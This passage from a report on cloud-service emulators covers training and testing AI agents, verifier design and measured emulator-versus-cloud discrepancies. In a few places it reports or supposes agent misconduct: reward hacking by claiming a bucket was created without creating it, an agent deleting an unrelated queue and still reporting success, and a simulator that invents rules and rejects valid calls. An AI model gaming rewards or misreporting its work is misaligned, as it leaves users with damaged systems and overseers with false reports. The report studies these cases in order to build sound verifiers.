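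On AWS, a new resource may take a moment to appear in a list, so a test that has to pass there must allow for the wait. The same test will also pass on an emulator where the resource appears at once, so it can't check whether the emulator reproduces the delay. Alchemy counts the absence of such delays, and of rate limits, among the emulator's advantages, which is reasonable for a developer who wants quick results.

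The test suite also matters more than it would in an ordinary software project. Alchemy decided not to send its repairs back to Floci because the agents produce them faster than any maintainer could review them. If a repair passes the test but gets the general rule wrong, a human may never notice. A test that passed on AWS in August also doesn't show how AWS behaves in December unless someone runs it there again.

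Where tests come from matters more than how many there are. robotocore's *The making of* describes another AWS emulator, which AI agents built in March 2026, and reports 20,974 passing tests across 147 services. That is about 53 times Alchemy's number, but you can't tell from the count how many of the expected answers came from AWS.

In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,000 code repositories for real tools and had a model rewrite the tools as self-contained Python programs. Each program has to pass unit tests, but the model also writes the tests, so they aren't an independent check. If it misunderstands a rule, it can put the same mistake into both the program and its tests. After a failed test, it may also simplify the program's internal logic, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their form. This may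 be good enough for producing varied training data, which is what Shi and colleagues want, but it would be a weak way to certify an imitation of AWS, whose source code is mostly unavailable anyway.

Checking an environment can also improve the agent that trains in it. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), researchers generated 500 synthetic web environments, then verified and repaired them in an average of 18 minutes each. An agent trained in the verified versions did better on other web benchmarks than agents trained in the raw ones. This is untested for cloud emulators, but 18 minutes is little time to spend on an environment that thousands of rollouts will use.

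### Learning from recorded calls

A model can also work from a record of how the real service behaved. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) wanted to test agents on personal applications without using anyone's private account. One of the applications was Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service.

People wrote valid calls for each tool. A model then made invalid versions, for instance by leaving out a required field or combining settings that contradict each other. The researchers sent the valid and invalid calls to the real service through test accounts and kept the replies. A model used these to write a Python program for each tool. Each program reads and updates a stored set of users, chats and calendars.

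Wang and colleagues tested fidelity on 50 recorded Lark traces, 25 successful and 25 failed. The programs agreed with Lark about success or failure in 47 cases. A baseline that relied only on documentation agreed in 29, which is only slightly better than chance. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, which the researchers attribute to constraints the model had invented, and accepted 8 of the 25 that Lark had rejected. An agent trained on the baseline would therefore learn to avoid some valid calls and rely on some invalid ones.

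The result fits the earlier finding that a model with only documentation and no imposed structure makes a poor emulator. However, 47 out of 50 doesn't measure accuracy over a whole rollout, because the researchers restored the state the real service had been in before each trace. This makes the comparison fair, since a simulator can't find a colleague's calendar that isn't in its records, but it also prevents errors in those records from affecting later traces. In a cloud task with dozens of calls, a network that the emulator wrongly deleted on the third call is still missing on the thirtieth.

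### A model in place of the tool

The best-known early example of model-simulated tools is ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). GPT-4 simulated the tools so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without building each tool first. Because a simulation can produce failures that would not occur with real tools, human reviewers judged whether each failure was realistic, and accepted 68.8% of them. The models involved are long out of date, and ToolEmu tested agents rather than training them. Its human check is still a good idea, though later projects often leave that judgement to another model.

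In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a simulator for training, the Generalist Tool Model (GTM). It has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They fine-tuned it on invented calls and replies for more than 20,000 tools, including faulty calls with suitable error messages. A larger model judged GTM's replies in multi-turn conversations and passed 86.7% of them.

An infrastructure task can need many calls, so a model whose single replies are usually sound may still not produce a coherent simulation. If each reply independently had an 86.7% chance of being sound, only about 24% of ten-call rollouts would be free of errors. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

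GTM worked well as a substitute for a search tool. Agents started with a score of 0.328 and peaked at 0.418 when trained on GTM, compared with 0.424 when trained on real searches. A training step took 105 seconds with GTM and 661 with real searches. GTM answers a query only about twice as fast as the search service, so much of the sixfold speedup probably comes from avoiding the service's limit of 40 requests a minute. A local emulator also avoids such limits.

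The result also needs a large qualification, because during training GTM received the correct answer to each question and used it to write the search results. This is possible when a task has a known answer in words. In a cloud task, the simulator would need to know the correct state of the account after every call, including mistaken calls, and a program that could supply that state would already be an emulator.

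The researchers also tried a document-retrieval tool unlike anything in GTM's training data. An agent that trained only on GTM improved its score from about 0.21 to 0.34 in 40 steps, but the score then collapsed as errors accumulated. Switching to the real tool after 30 steps avoided the collapse and gave a final score of 0.41, about the same as training on the real tool throughout. But it took only about 15% less time. Ren and colleagues also compared GTM's invented tools with more than 39,000 real ones from an online marketplace. GTM's training data didn't cover some of the real tools, including server-management utilities and tools tied to particular platforms, and cloud APIs fall roughly into these categories.

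*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a model to simulate everything outside the agent. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, generates the task, simulates the user and the tools, and assigns the reward. After another copy of Qwen3-8B was trained in this environment, its score on a benchmark of multi-turn tool calls rose from 39.9 to 46.4. Its scores on three sets of customer-service tasks rose by about two to three points, well within the margin of error.

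The approach compared well with environments made of code. *Agent World Model* (2026) generates 1,000 environments as programs with databases. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, that project's agent of the same size scored 39.8 on the multi-turn benchmark, though it did better on the airline tasks. So running real code isn't obviously necessary for general skill with tools.

Tang and colleagues argue that a simulator needn't reproduce the world. If an agent is learning to use a weather service, the accuracy of the simulated forecast matters little as long as the agent picks the right tool, fills in the city and date, and reads the reply correctly. One of their results supports this argument. Replacing the simulator with a far larger model lowered the multi-turn score to 41.3, although they suspect that compressing the larger model may have contributed to the drop. The agent's benchmark gains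 are therefore weak evidence of how faithful the simulation was.

The argument is persuasive for weather but much weaker for infrastructure. An infrastructure agent has to learn, for example, whether AWS refuses to delete a network that is still in use. If a plausible reply gets this wrong, the agent learns something false about AWS, however well it formats its calls.

### Keeping the story straight

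Shi and colleagues describe model-simulated tools as prone to hallucination and inconsistent state tracking. Tang and colleagues had another model rate 100 simulated rollouts for internal consistency. The rollouts scored 4.37 out of 5, and those with tools that keep state scored 4.72. But the judge had no real service to compare them with. The training tasks also involved at most three turns of tool use, so they leave the forty-call queue example largely untested.

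Inconsistent replies also make the reward noisy. If the simulator rejects a deletion in one rollout and allows the identical deletion in another, the second rollout may earn a higher reward even though the agent acted no better. An emulator that starts each rollout from the same state doesn't add this noise.

There are also no records for a verifier to inspect, so a model has to judge the transcript, which is less reliable than looking up whether the queue exists. When Tang and colleagues compared their model judge with a rule-based scorer, the scorer rejected 28% of the attempts the judge had approved. A manual check of 20 rejected attempts showed that some of the rules were too strict, so the judge's true error rate is probably lower.

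For cloud work, then, code should hold the state, and a language model can write text that doesn't affect it, such as a customer's message or the wording of an error. Bhatnagar and colleagues similarly require error codes to match the real cloud exactly but allow the accompanying messages to differ. They suggest that a model could write more helpful messages than the provider does, explaining the cause of a failure and proposing a repair. Developers would welcome such messages, but an agent trained with them might come to depend on hints that AWS doesn't give.

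## How is an agent trained or tested on an emulator?

Testing an agent on an emulator follows the same steps as a training rollout. In a test, the tester records the score at the end, while in training, software uses the score to adjust the model. A mistake in the emulator that distorts the score therefore also distorts what the agent learns if it happens during training.

### One attempt from start to finish

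Suppose the web shop needs a queue for returned goods, named "returns". It also has an unused queue named "orders-trial", left over from before the shop opened, which the owner wants to delete. One attempt at this task goes as follows:

1. The environment software starts a fresh copy of the emulator and loads a starting state. Here that is the "orders" queue with three customers' orders in it, the empty "orders-trial" queue and the "shop-pictures" bucket.
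2. The software gives the agent the task in words, sometimes with documentation for the API.
3. The agent sends a call, reads the reply and chooses the next call, until it declares the job finished or reaches a limit.
4. The verifier reads the emulator's records and checks them against what the task required.
5. The verifier turns the result into a score, which in training is the reward.
6. The software discards the copy, so that the next attempt begins from the same state.

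OpenEnv, a toolkit for building training environments, gives every environment the same three functions. `reset()` starts a new attempt, `step()` carries out one action, and `state()` returns the environment's current state. Training code written for a game can then run a cloud emulator with few changes.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is a complete version of this loop for testing agents on office software. It has replicas of Slack (messaging), Box (file storage), Linear (project tracking) and Google Calendar, each of which keeps its records in a database. Every attempt gets its own clone of a template database, so many attempts can run at once. The agent writes commands for the real address, such as slack.com, and the software replaces it with the replica's address before sending the call. This way, forgetting to override an address can't send a call to the real service.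 An attempt ends when the agent says it has finished, after 40 turns, or after eight minutes.

If the emulator's starting state contains only what the task mentions, the agent has nothing else to damage, and the verifier can't distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. Pysklo and colleagues add distractors, which are records that resemble the ones the agent is meant to use, to some starting states.

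### Two ways to check the result

Now suppose the agent lists every queue whose name begins with "orders", assumes both are leftovers and deletes them. It then creates "returns" and reports success.

| Resource | Before | After | Requested change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "returns" queue | Absent | Present | Yes |
| "orders-trial" queue | Present, empty | Absent | Yes |
| "orders" queue | Present, three orders | Absent | No |
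| "shop-pictures" bucket | Present | Present | No change |

A simple verifier checks only the resources named in the task. It gives full marks because "returns" exists and "orders-trial" is gone, even though the shop has lost three orders.

The verifier in *Agent-Diff* compares the whole state before and after. It takes a snapshot of every table at both points, matches the records by their identifiers, and lists everything that the agent added, deleted or modified. The task comes with a set of assertions, such as "one queue named 'returns' added". Every change has to match an assertion or involve only fields that the task's author chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. The score for the task is

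score = *clean* × (number of assertions that hold)

where *clean* is 1 if there are no unexplained changes and 0 if there are any. In the example both assertions hold, but nothing explains the deletion of "orders", so *clean* is 0 and the agent scores 0 instead of 2.

Checking the state also has an advantage over comparing the agent's calls with a model answer, because there are usually several correct ways to do a job and a verifier that expects one sequence of calls will fail the others.

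Whole-state comparison takes more work, though, because the author has to anticipate every legitimate change. Cloud services create some resources by themselves, such as logs, and these could cause an agent that did everything right to fail. Ignoring more fields solves this, but the verifier can then miss unwanted changes. If an agent deletes an empty queue and recreates it under the same name, the only difference may be the creation time, which the author has probably set the verifier to ignore.

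Some mistakes don't show up in the final state. An agent could make the picture bucket public for a minute and then make it private again, or read customer data it had no reason to open. To catch these mistakes, the verifier also needs a log of the agent's calls, which an emulator can easily supply because every call passes through it.

### Tests on copies of office software

*Agent-Diff* has 224 tasks. A typical one needs at least five calls, the longest needs 24, and about a quarter involve deleting something. Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models three times on each task. Without documentation, the models' pass rates ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 76% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer models have since overtaken all nine, so these figures are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

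The effect of documentation is probably more lasting. Giving the agents the relevant API documentation raised the average pass rate by 7 percentage points. On Box, the benefit came mostly in tasks that use Hubs, a feature whose API appeared in July 2025, too late for most of the models' training data. Scores on those tasks rose by 19 points, compared with about 3 on other Box tasks. A replica can therefore test whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar API from its documentation, a useful skill because cloud providers keep adding calls.

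Pysklo and colleagues also used a model to label how agents dealt with problems. Of the runs labeled with at least one such response, DeepSeek-V3.2 verified prerequisites in 69% and Llama 4 Scout in 20%. Agents waited before retrying in only 0.3% of runs overall. An agent has little reason to wait on a replica that writes each change straight to its database, but waiting is often the right response on AWS.

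Pysklo and colleagues aim for their replicas to behave identically to the real services on the requests that their tasks need. To check this, they sent the same requests to both and compared the structure of the replies, including field names, data types and error codes. The values in the replies and the data that the service stores may still differ. Agents also make requests that no task needs, especially when they have no documentation and have to explore. Models can still be compared fairly because they all face the same replica, but a model that passes 76% of tasks on the replica may not pass 76% on the real services.

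*SlackBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can piece together information from across a simulated workspace. The workspaces follow academic research projects, with Slack conversations tied to GitHub repositories, Google Docs and experiment results. The best of 33 models and agent set-ups reached about 80% accuracy, and most scored below 66%. Agents did better, and used fewer tokens, when they read exported files from the command line than when they used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to an agent, so a low score may partly reflect the interface. The benchmark mainly tests understanding of a workspace, so it provides less evidence about whether an agent can change one safely.

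Less has been published about emulators of payment services. Y Combinator's *Arga Labs* describes a start-up that sells replicas of Stripe, Slack, GitHub and other services and lets customers run thousands of copies in parallel. Y Combinator is promoting a company it invested in, and the description includes no test results.

### Infrastructure code on LocalStack

IaC-Eval is a benchmark of 458 plain-language requests for AWS infrastructure. The model under test answers each one with a Terraform file. The original benchmark contacted AWS to check these files. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) replaced AWS with LocalStack.

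The benchmark used an emulator instead of AWS so that testers would not have to manage AWS accounts and credentials, and so that a development error could not create real resources. The emulator also kept test runs from interfering with each other, made results independent of any one account's settings, and avoided slowdowns from network delays and AWS's rate limits.

Each file goes through two checks. Technical validation requires Terraform to initialise the file and produce a plan. Intent validation uses a set of rules to check whether the planned infrastructure is what the user asked for. Terraform never applies the plan, so LocalStack never has to create the resources.

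This means that the study tells us little about LocalStack's fidelity. GPT-4o, the model that Nekrasov and colleagues tested, made 774 technical errors when it had no documentation. They sorted these by where the error appeared:

- 94.5% were schema errors, where the file breaks the rules for what each resource accepts. The largest group, 326 errors, consisted of arguments that the resource doesn't have. According to the change history of Terraform's AWS plug-in, about 95% of these arguments had never existed.
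- 4.0% were runtime errors.
- 1.5% were syntax errors.

The likely cause of the error was that the model stated something false about Terraform or AWS in 65.0% of cases, and that it left out something necessary in 26.5%.

Terraform can find nearly all of these errors without any cloud. Even the 31 runtime errors came from missing files, badly configured plug-ins and an invalid version number, and none came from the cloud rejecting a request. A file that specifies a bucket name another customer already owns could pass both checks and then fail on AWS.

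Nekrasov and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the documentation in several forms:

| What GPT-4o received | Passed technical validation | Of those, passed intent validation | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Relevant passages from the documentation | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% |
| The same information organised as a graph of resources and their arguments | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
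| The graph with descriptions written by a model | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% |

(The abstract gives 75.3% as the technical rate, but the detailed results show that it is the intent rate.)

Documentation more than doubled the share of files that were valid but hardly changed how often a valid file matched the request. For example, when a request called for a serverless cluster for streaming data, GPT-4o wrote a valid file for an ordinary cluster. Among the valid files that didn't match the request, a third had the wrong kind of resource and 29% were missing a resource. The rest used outdated resources or configured the right ones badly. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably make far fewer schema errors, but a valid plan that is wrong is more dangerous than a schema error because nothing stops it from going ahead.

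The researchers also had to repair the benchmark. Only 59% of the original reference answers had produced a plan, and 117 of the 458 sets of rules contained errors or were too strict. Their scores are not comparable with earlier ones because of both these repairs and the switch to an emulator.

This kind of test doesn't require an emulator. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) asks models to make 100 changes to existing AWS codebases. It then converts the result into a template describing the resources and runs unit tests on the template, without deploying anything. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, completed 34% of the tasks. This method works well for checking whether a description is right, but it can't show what happens after deployment. Some benchmarks do deploy the resources. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) summarises one called IaCGen, with 153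 AWS scenarios, in which between 54.6% and 91.6% of deployments succeeded within ten rounds of feedback.

### A repair job

Some faults appear only when several services run together. LocalStack's *Give Your Coding Agent a Real Cloud to Break* (August 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repaired one such fault on the emulator.

The system under repair processes stock lists. One Lambda function reads a file from S3 and puts each row on an SQS queue. A second function takes the messages in batches of ten and writes them to a database. If one row in a batch is malformed, the second function fails, and SQS redelivers all ten messages. The function then writes the nine good rows again, with new random identifiers. After five deliveries, the database has 45 records instead of nine, and all ten messages end up in the dead-letter queue.

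LocalStack gave the agent a bug report that described the symptoms and what a repair had to achieve, but not the cause. The agent deployed the system on the emulator and reproduced both symptoms. It changed the function to report only the failed message, so that SQS would redeliver only that message. It also replaced the random identifiers with ones made from the product, location and date, so that a repeated write would overwrite the old record instead of adding another. With a new test file, the database held nine records and the dead-letter queue held one message.

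The job took about 17 minutes, $4.60 in model usage and 32 calls to LocalStack's tools. The agent shortened the queue's visibility timeout from 300 seconds to 4 and restored it afterwards, so that it didn't have to wait 25 minutes for five deliveries.

Still, this is a single run by a company that sells the emulator, and its staff checked the result by hand on the emulator, not on AWS. The set-up also helped the agent, because the prompt told it to rely on LocalStack's tracing tool, which accounted for half of its tool calls. LocalStack says it would take three separate AWS services to approximate this tool. LocalStack also had to switch on permission checks, which are off by default. Without them, every call succeeds regardless of its permissions, so the agent could have produced a repair that AWS would reject.

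After the agent redeployed the system, the connection between the queue and the second function came back disabled. The agent noticed and re-enabled it, but LocalStack doesn't say whether the same thing would have happened on AWS. With the new identifiers, if a product has two stock updates for the same location and date, the later write now replaces the earlier one. That may be fine for this business, or it may lose data. The final test could not have revealed this problem because its nine good rows were all for different products.

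### How much training on emulators is public

The work covered so far in this section tests agents without training them. Public reports of reinforcement learning on a cloud emulator are much rarer, and the clearest example is small. For *AWS Cloud Operations*, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Sizzing trained a model on a modified copy of the MiniStack emulator. The model learned first from example commands and then through reinforcement learning, on a single graphics processor with eight rollouts in parallel.

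The project's overview page, also titled *AWS Cloud Operations*, describes more than 120 tasks in five tiers of difficulty, which the agent carries out with ordinary AWS commands. Sizzing also added several defences against reward hacking, where an agent earns the reward without doing the job. For instance, an agent could print "bucket created" without creating a bucket. Checking the emulator's records instead of the agent's output would catch this.

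Sizzing reports that "exact match" rose from 39% to 89%, presumably meaning the share of commands identical to the expected ones. Success on intermediate-tier tasks rose from 81% to 87%. The larger gain therefore seems to be in writing commands in the expected form, which is useful but easier than completing a task. The project measured these results itself, on its own tasks. According to *AWS RL Environment Internals*, the same software can send the agent's commands to real AWS instead of the emulator, so running the trained model both ways would be an easy and informative experiment.

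Other public training is similar but doesn't use a cloud emulator. *IaC-Guard-V* describes TerraFormer, a 14-billion-parameter model that was trained with a verifier's feedback to write Terraform code and outperformed models 50 times its size on correctness and security. A verifier can judge much of the code's correctness and security from the code itself and the Terraform plan.

Shi and colleagues used their rewritten tools to record simulated conversations between users and an assistant, then trained models to imitate them. On some benchmarks, the resulting models matched or beat the developer's own instruction-tuned versions. Shi and colleagues also found that more than 75% of the tools in three existing training datasets only retrieve information. Agents trained on those datasets would get little practice in creating, changing or deleting anything, which is most of what an infrastructure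 agent does.

AI companies rarely publish the environments they train on, so private use of emulators may be much more common than the public record suggests.

### Training in real accounts instead

The most detailed public account of training an infrastructure agent comes from Rong and colleagues, who used real Alibaba Cloud accounts. Their agent follows the instructions in the company's documentation to check whether they still work in the web console. The company estimates that keeping the documentation current would take 4 million of these checks a year, and people complete less than 1% of them.

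Software regularly changes the login details of the accounts in the pool and monitors their finances. Terraform templates prepare each account by building everything from scratch under random names, so the same template works in any account. If the agent still finds something missing, it can ask a second agent to write and run code that creates it.

Where possible, the reward comes from Alibaba Cloud's audit log, which records API calls. A rule for each task checks whether the log contains the expected call with the right settings. If no call can prove that a task succeeded, two language models judge the attempt, and the system discards the attempt if they disagree. On 308 expert-labelled attempts, the pair was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a single judge.

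Training had two stages. The model first imitated about 160,000 individual steps, taken from successful attempts and from its own exploration of the console, and then went through reinforcement learning. The final test had 278 tasks, all scored from the audit log:

| Model | Tasks completed (average of three runs) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, before training | 43.28% | 0.56 yuan |
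| After imitation | 56.89% | 0.56 yuan |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 63.52% | 0.56 yuan |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 65.34% | 7.00 yuan |

Reinforcement learning added 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 10. The trained model performed nearly as well as Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 8% of the cost.

As described in the first section, better preparation of the accounts, with no training, raised the score on virtual-server tasks from 33.81% to 84.39%. That 51-point gain is more than twice the 20 points that both stages of training added on the 278 tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that anyone building a training environment should get the starting state right before working on the learning method.

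One behaviour the agent learned shows how much the choice of verifier matters. The task was to disable automatic renewal on a database where it was already off. Before reinforcement learning, the agent did nothing and failed. Afterwards, it switched renewal on so that it could switch it off again. Rong and colleagues present this as advanced reasoning, and it is the right behaviour for checking documentation, where the purpose is to try out the procedure. But a customer who wanted renewal off would not want an agent to switch it on first. A verifier that compared the state before and after would find no change and could accept doing nothing, whereas the audit-log rule requires the call to appear in the log.

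The log would also record the deletion of a resource unrelated to the task, so a verifier could detect it. But Rong and colleagues describe rules that check for expected calls and mention none that penalise unexpected ones. A verifier that checks only for expected calls would miss the deletion even if the agent trained on a real cloud.

Real accounts provided the service's actual behaviour, including its delays and constantly changing console, and a log that the agent could not fake. An API emulator couldn't have replaced them, because the agent works in the console. Nobody has trained the same agent on an imitation, so it is unclear how much this realism contributed to the result.

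The team needed accounts as well as templates for thousands of procedures, and it has to keep regenerating the templates as Alibaba Cloud changes its services. It also can't afford to test procedures that need expensive hardware as often as the others. Despite this preparation, missing or unsuitable resources were the largest cause of failure in the final test. For example, some tasks needed a database backup, which the service creates only on a 24-hour cycle. An emulator could include the backup in its starting state.

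## How often do emulators and real services behave differently?

When an emulator responds incorrectly during training, the agent learns from the error. In the broadest published measurement of how often this could happen, Mazhar and colleagues found discrepancies in 94 of the 255 APIs they compared (37%).

The 37% figure is a share of APIs, where an API is one kind of request, such as creating a container. An API counts as discrepant if any use of it can behave differently on the emulator than on the real service. Discrepancies typically appear only with particular parameter values, or when calls come in a particular order. An agent would therefore not get wrong answers to 37% of its calls, and how many it gets depends on what it does.

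### How the comparison worked

The researchers used differential testing to compare Azurite with Azure's Blob, Queue and Table storage, and LocalStack with AWS's S3 and DynamoDB. They sent the same calls to each emulator and to the real services it imitates.

A program called a fuzzer generated the calls. It started with ordinary parameter values and varied them within the limits given in the provider's machine-readable specification, so most of the calls were valid. It also identified which calls depend on others and ordered them accordingly. For example, it created a container before uploading a file to it.

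After each call, the researchers compared the status codes, error codes and messages. They also checked the stored data, because two systems can return the same reply but store different data. When something differed, they ended that sequence, reproduced the difference and traced it to its cause in the emulator's source code. The fuzzer ran on each emulator for more than ten hours, until it stopped finding anything new.

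All the calls went through SDKs, which reject some malformed requests before sending them. This suits a study of software developers, who rarely write raw requests, but an agent that writes its own HTTP requests could run into further discrepancies. *Understanding and Improving the Fidelity of Local Developer Testing for Cloud-Based Software* (Mazhar, 2024), an earlier thesis on the same work, reports that limited cloud credits restricted the fuzzing to the Python SDKs.

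| Service | Emulator | APIs | Discrepant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Blob (files) | Azurite | 72 | 31 (43%) |
| Azure Queue | Azurite | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| Azure Table | Azurite | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| AWS S3 (files) | LocalStack | 97 | 33 (34%) |
| AWS DynamoDB (database) | LocalStack | 53 | 27 (51%) |
| Total | | 255 | 94 (37%) |

DynamoDB's rate is high mainly because LocalStack lacked many of its features. Unimplemented calls made up 74% of the DynamoDB discrepancies, compared with 16% for S3 and 18% for the Azure services. Missing calls are the easiest discrepancies to handle, since a team can list them and design tasks that avoid them.

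The emulators' own support labels were a poor guide to which APIs matched the real services. Of the 94 discrepant APIs, 37 were labeled fully supported. Of those, 22 had passed all five kinds of test that LocalStack uses to certify a call, and the other 15 were on Azurite's list of supported calls. Certification tests presumably use mostly ordinary parameter values, while the fuzzer targeted unusual ones.

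### Why the behaviour differs

The 94 APIs had 98 discrepancies in total, since some had more than one. Mazhar and colleagues attributed 45 to software defects (including missing features), 32 to incomplete specifications, and 21 to behaviour that the specifications don't address.

A lock in Azure's Blob storage shows how a specification can be incomplete. A program can take out a "lease" on a file, which stops other programs from changing it, and can later change the lease's ID. The new ID must be a GUID, a standard format for long identifiers. Azure rejects anything else with error 400, but Azurite accepted any text. The machine-readable specification leaves out the format, so the code that Azurite generates from it doesn't check for it. Across the whole Blob service, the specification gives constraints for only 63 of 107 parameters. Microsoft's *Lease Container*, the reference page for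 the equivalent lock on a container, gives the format requirement in prose. A learned emulator might do better here, since a language model can read that page.

Permission rules have the same problem, because providers usually describe them in prose. Both emulators often accepted calls that lacked the necessary authorisation, which accounts for 8% of the discrepancies. One such call, PutBucketAcl, changes who can access an S3 bucket. Azurite still has a gap of this kind, according to Microsoft's current documentation. When a program logs in with a token, Azurite checks who issued the token and whether it has expired, but not its signature or permissions.

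Deletion is the main example of behaviour that the specifications leave out. When a program asks Azure to delete a container, Azure replies with 202, meaning "accepted", and then removes the contents in the background, which takes longer the more there is to delete. If the program tries to create a container with the same name in the meantime, it gets error 409 and a message that the container is being deleted. Azurite finishes the deletion before it replies, so the program can create the new container immediately. The specification doesn't cover whether a call finishes its work before replying, so an emulator can comply with it fully and still behave differently from Azure.

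The specifications also don't define how a service should respond when a request refers to something that doesn't exist. If a program asks S3 for a bucket's metrics configuration and nobody has set one, S3 returns error 404, but LocalStack returned 200 and an empty configuration. LocalStack also reported success when a program deleted a configuration that had never existed. Eleven of the S3 discrepancies were of this kind.

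Ordinary bugs account for most of the remaining differences. For example, *Restore_Object* brings an archived S3 file back into use. If the file name is wrong, S3 returns a 404 error with a message that the key doesn't exist. LocalStack returned a 500 (internal error) because its code tried to read the storage class of a file that wasn't there. Both systems refuse the call, but a 404 indicates that the agent should correct the name, while a 500 usually suggests trying again later.

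In two cases the bug was in the real cloud service. A lease on a file has to last between 15 and 60 seconds, and Azurite correctly rejected a far longer duration with error 400, while Azure crashed on the same value and returned error 500. An emulator can therefore differ from the real service because the emulator is correct. For training, it would still be better to match the real service, at least until the provider fixes the bug.

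### When the reply gives nothing away

In seven cases the emulator and the cloud returned identical responses but stored different things. The most worrying case is *Container_Restore*, which recovers a deleted container. Azurite and Azure both reported success, but Azure restored the container with its contents, while Azurite created a new, empty one.

Azure can restore a deleted container only if the account has soft delete switched on, according to Microsoft's *BlobServiceClient.UndeleteBlobContainerAsync Method*. Soft delete keeps deleted containers for a set period, during which the Restore Container call can recover their contents and properties, according to Microsoft's *Restore Container*. Microsoft's *Azure Blob storage* (2021) announced that new accounts created in the web portal would have soft delete on by default, with a recovery period of seven days.

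An agent might delete the web shop's picture container by mistake and then restore it. On Azurite, the container comes back empty, but an agent that trusts the reply will report that the pictures are back, and a verifier that checks only whether the container exists will pass it. A more careful agent will look inside, find nothing, and may wrongly conclude that restoring doesn't work, even though it does on an Azure account with soft delete.

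A later Azurite release fixed another silent fault. Listing containers without requesting their metadata used to clear that metadata on the server, according to the changelog reproduced by Socket, a software security company. Listing should never change anything, and it is a natural check before a risky action. If a verifier compared the whole state before and after the task, an agent could have lost its reward for making this check and kept it by skipping the check.

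Another 44 discrepancies changed both the reply and the stored state. These are easier to notice, but they can still ruin a rollout because every later call works with the wrong state. The study ended each sequence at the first difference, so it doesn't show how these errors build up.

### The effect on real test suites

Mazhar and colleagues also ran the existing tests of ten open-source projects on the emulators and on the real services. This is closer to a rollout than single calls are, because each test makes a series of calls towards some goal. Of the 893 tests that use a cloud service, 100 gave different results in the two places, or about 11%. The differences came from five of the projects:

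| Project | Tests that use the cloud | Different results | Pass on the emulator, fail in the cloud | Fail on the emulator, pass in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DurableTask | 101 | 79 | 79 | 0 |
| Alpakka | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Orleans | 247 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| ServiceStack | 187 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Streamstone | 75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Individual projects vary widely around this average. DurableTask, a Microsoft framework for long-running workflows, accounts for most of the differences. One of its tests deletes a container and creates it again under the same name, which always works on Azurite but fails on Azure while the deletion is in progress. The other five projects had no differences. Differences could be just as unevenly spread across an agent's tasks, so a team can't assume that a tenth of its own rollouts would go wrong.

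The tests used 43 of the 105 Azure storage APIs, and 12 of those behaved differently in the emulator and the real service. Mazhar and colleagues report in their slides that fixing nine of the 12 would remove every difference in the Azure results. That is encouraging for anyone repairing an emulator for a fixed set of tasks. It may be less encouraging for training agents, which explore and could easily call some of the 62 APIs that the developers' tests didn't use.

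In these five projects, 339 tests called at least one API that behaved differently on the emulator and the real service, but 239 of them still gave the same result on both.

Among single calls, the fuzzer found more that the emulator wrongly refused than wrongly accepted. In the test suites, by contrast, 96 of the 100 differences were tests that passed on the emulator and failed in the cloud.

Selection probably explains much of this. Nine of the ten projects run their automated tests on an emulator, so developers notice and respond when a good test fails there, but have no reason to investigate one that wrongly passes. Reinforcement learning selects similarly. The agent gives up methods that the emulator wrongly refuses, since they earn no reward, and keeps methods that it wrongly accepts. Even if an emulator erred equally often in both directions, the errors that remain in the trained agent's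 methods could be mostly wrong acceptances.

### Which way the emulator errs

For an agent, how an emulator differs from the real service matters more than why. The emulator can accept calls that the real service rejects, reject calls that the real service accepts, or report success without producing the effect. It can also reject the same call as the real service but return a different error.

| Direction | Example | On the emulator | On the real service |
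|---|---|---|---|
| Laxer | Delete a network that still has an internet gateway | Deleted | Refused |
| Stricter | Back up a DynamoDB table | "Unknown operation" | Backup created |
| Success without the effect | Restore a deleted container | Success, but the container is empty | Success, with the contents back |
| Different error | Restore an S3 file that doesn't exist | 500, internal error | 404, no such key |

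Mazhar and colleagues count 98 discrepancies. The emulator is laxer than the real service in 35, stricter in 45, and returns a different error in 18. Because these categories account for all 98, they must include the seven silent cases, although those cases fit none of the categories' definitions.

#### Laxer

Bhatnagar and colleagues cite the network example as a known issue in LocalStack, with Moto as its backend. A virtual private cloud is a customer's isolated network, and an internet gateway connects it to the outside world. AWS rejects a DeleteVpc call with the error "DependencyViolation" while a gateway is attached, but the emulator deleted the network anyway. An agent trained on the emulator has no reason to learn that it must detach the gateway first.

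The software-testing term for this direction, where the real service is stricter than the emulator, is "deployment safety violation", but the consequences are usually less serious than the name suggests. The real service normally checks a request before changing anything, so an agent that has learned a bad habit gets a refusal. When an agent tries to delete the network on AWS, it gets an error and the network is still there. The agent can then read the error, detach the gateway and try again, which takes a few extra calls.

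The refusal protects less when it comes partway through a job. Suppose the shop's owner wants the picture container emptied, and the agent tries to do this by deleting and recreating it, as it learned to do on Azurite. Following its own rules, Azure deletes the container but rejects the request to recreate it. If the agent's script stops at that error, the shop has nowhere to put new pictures.

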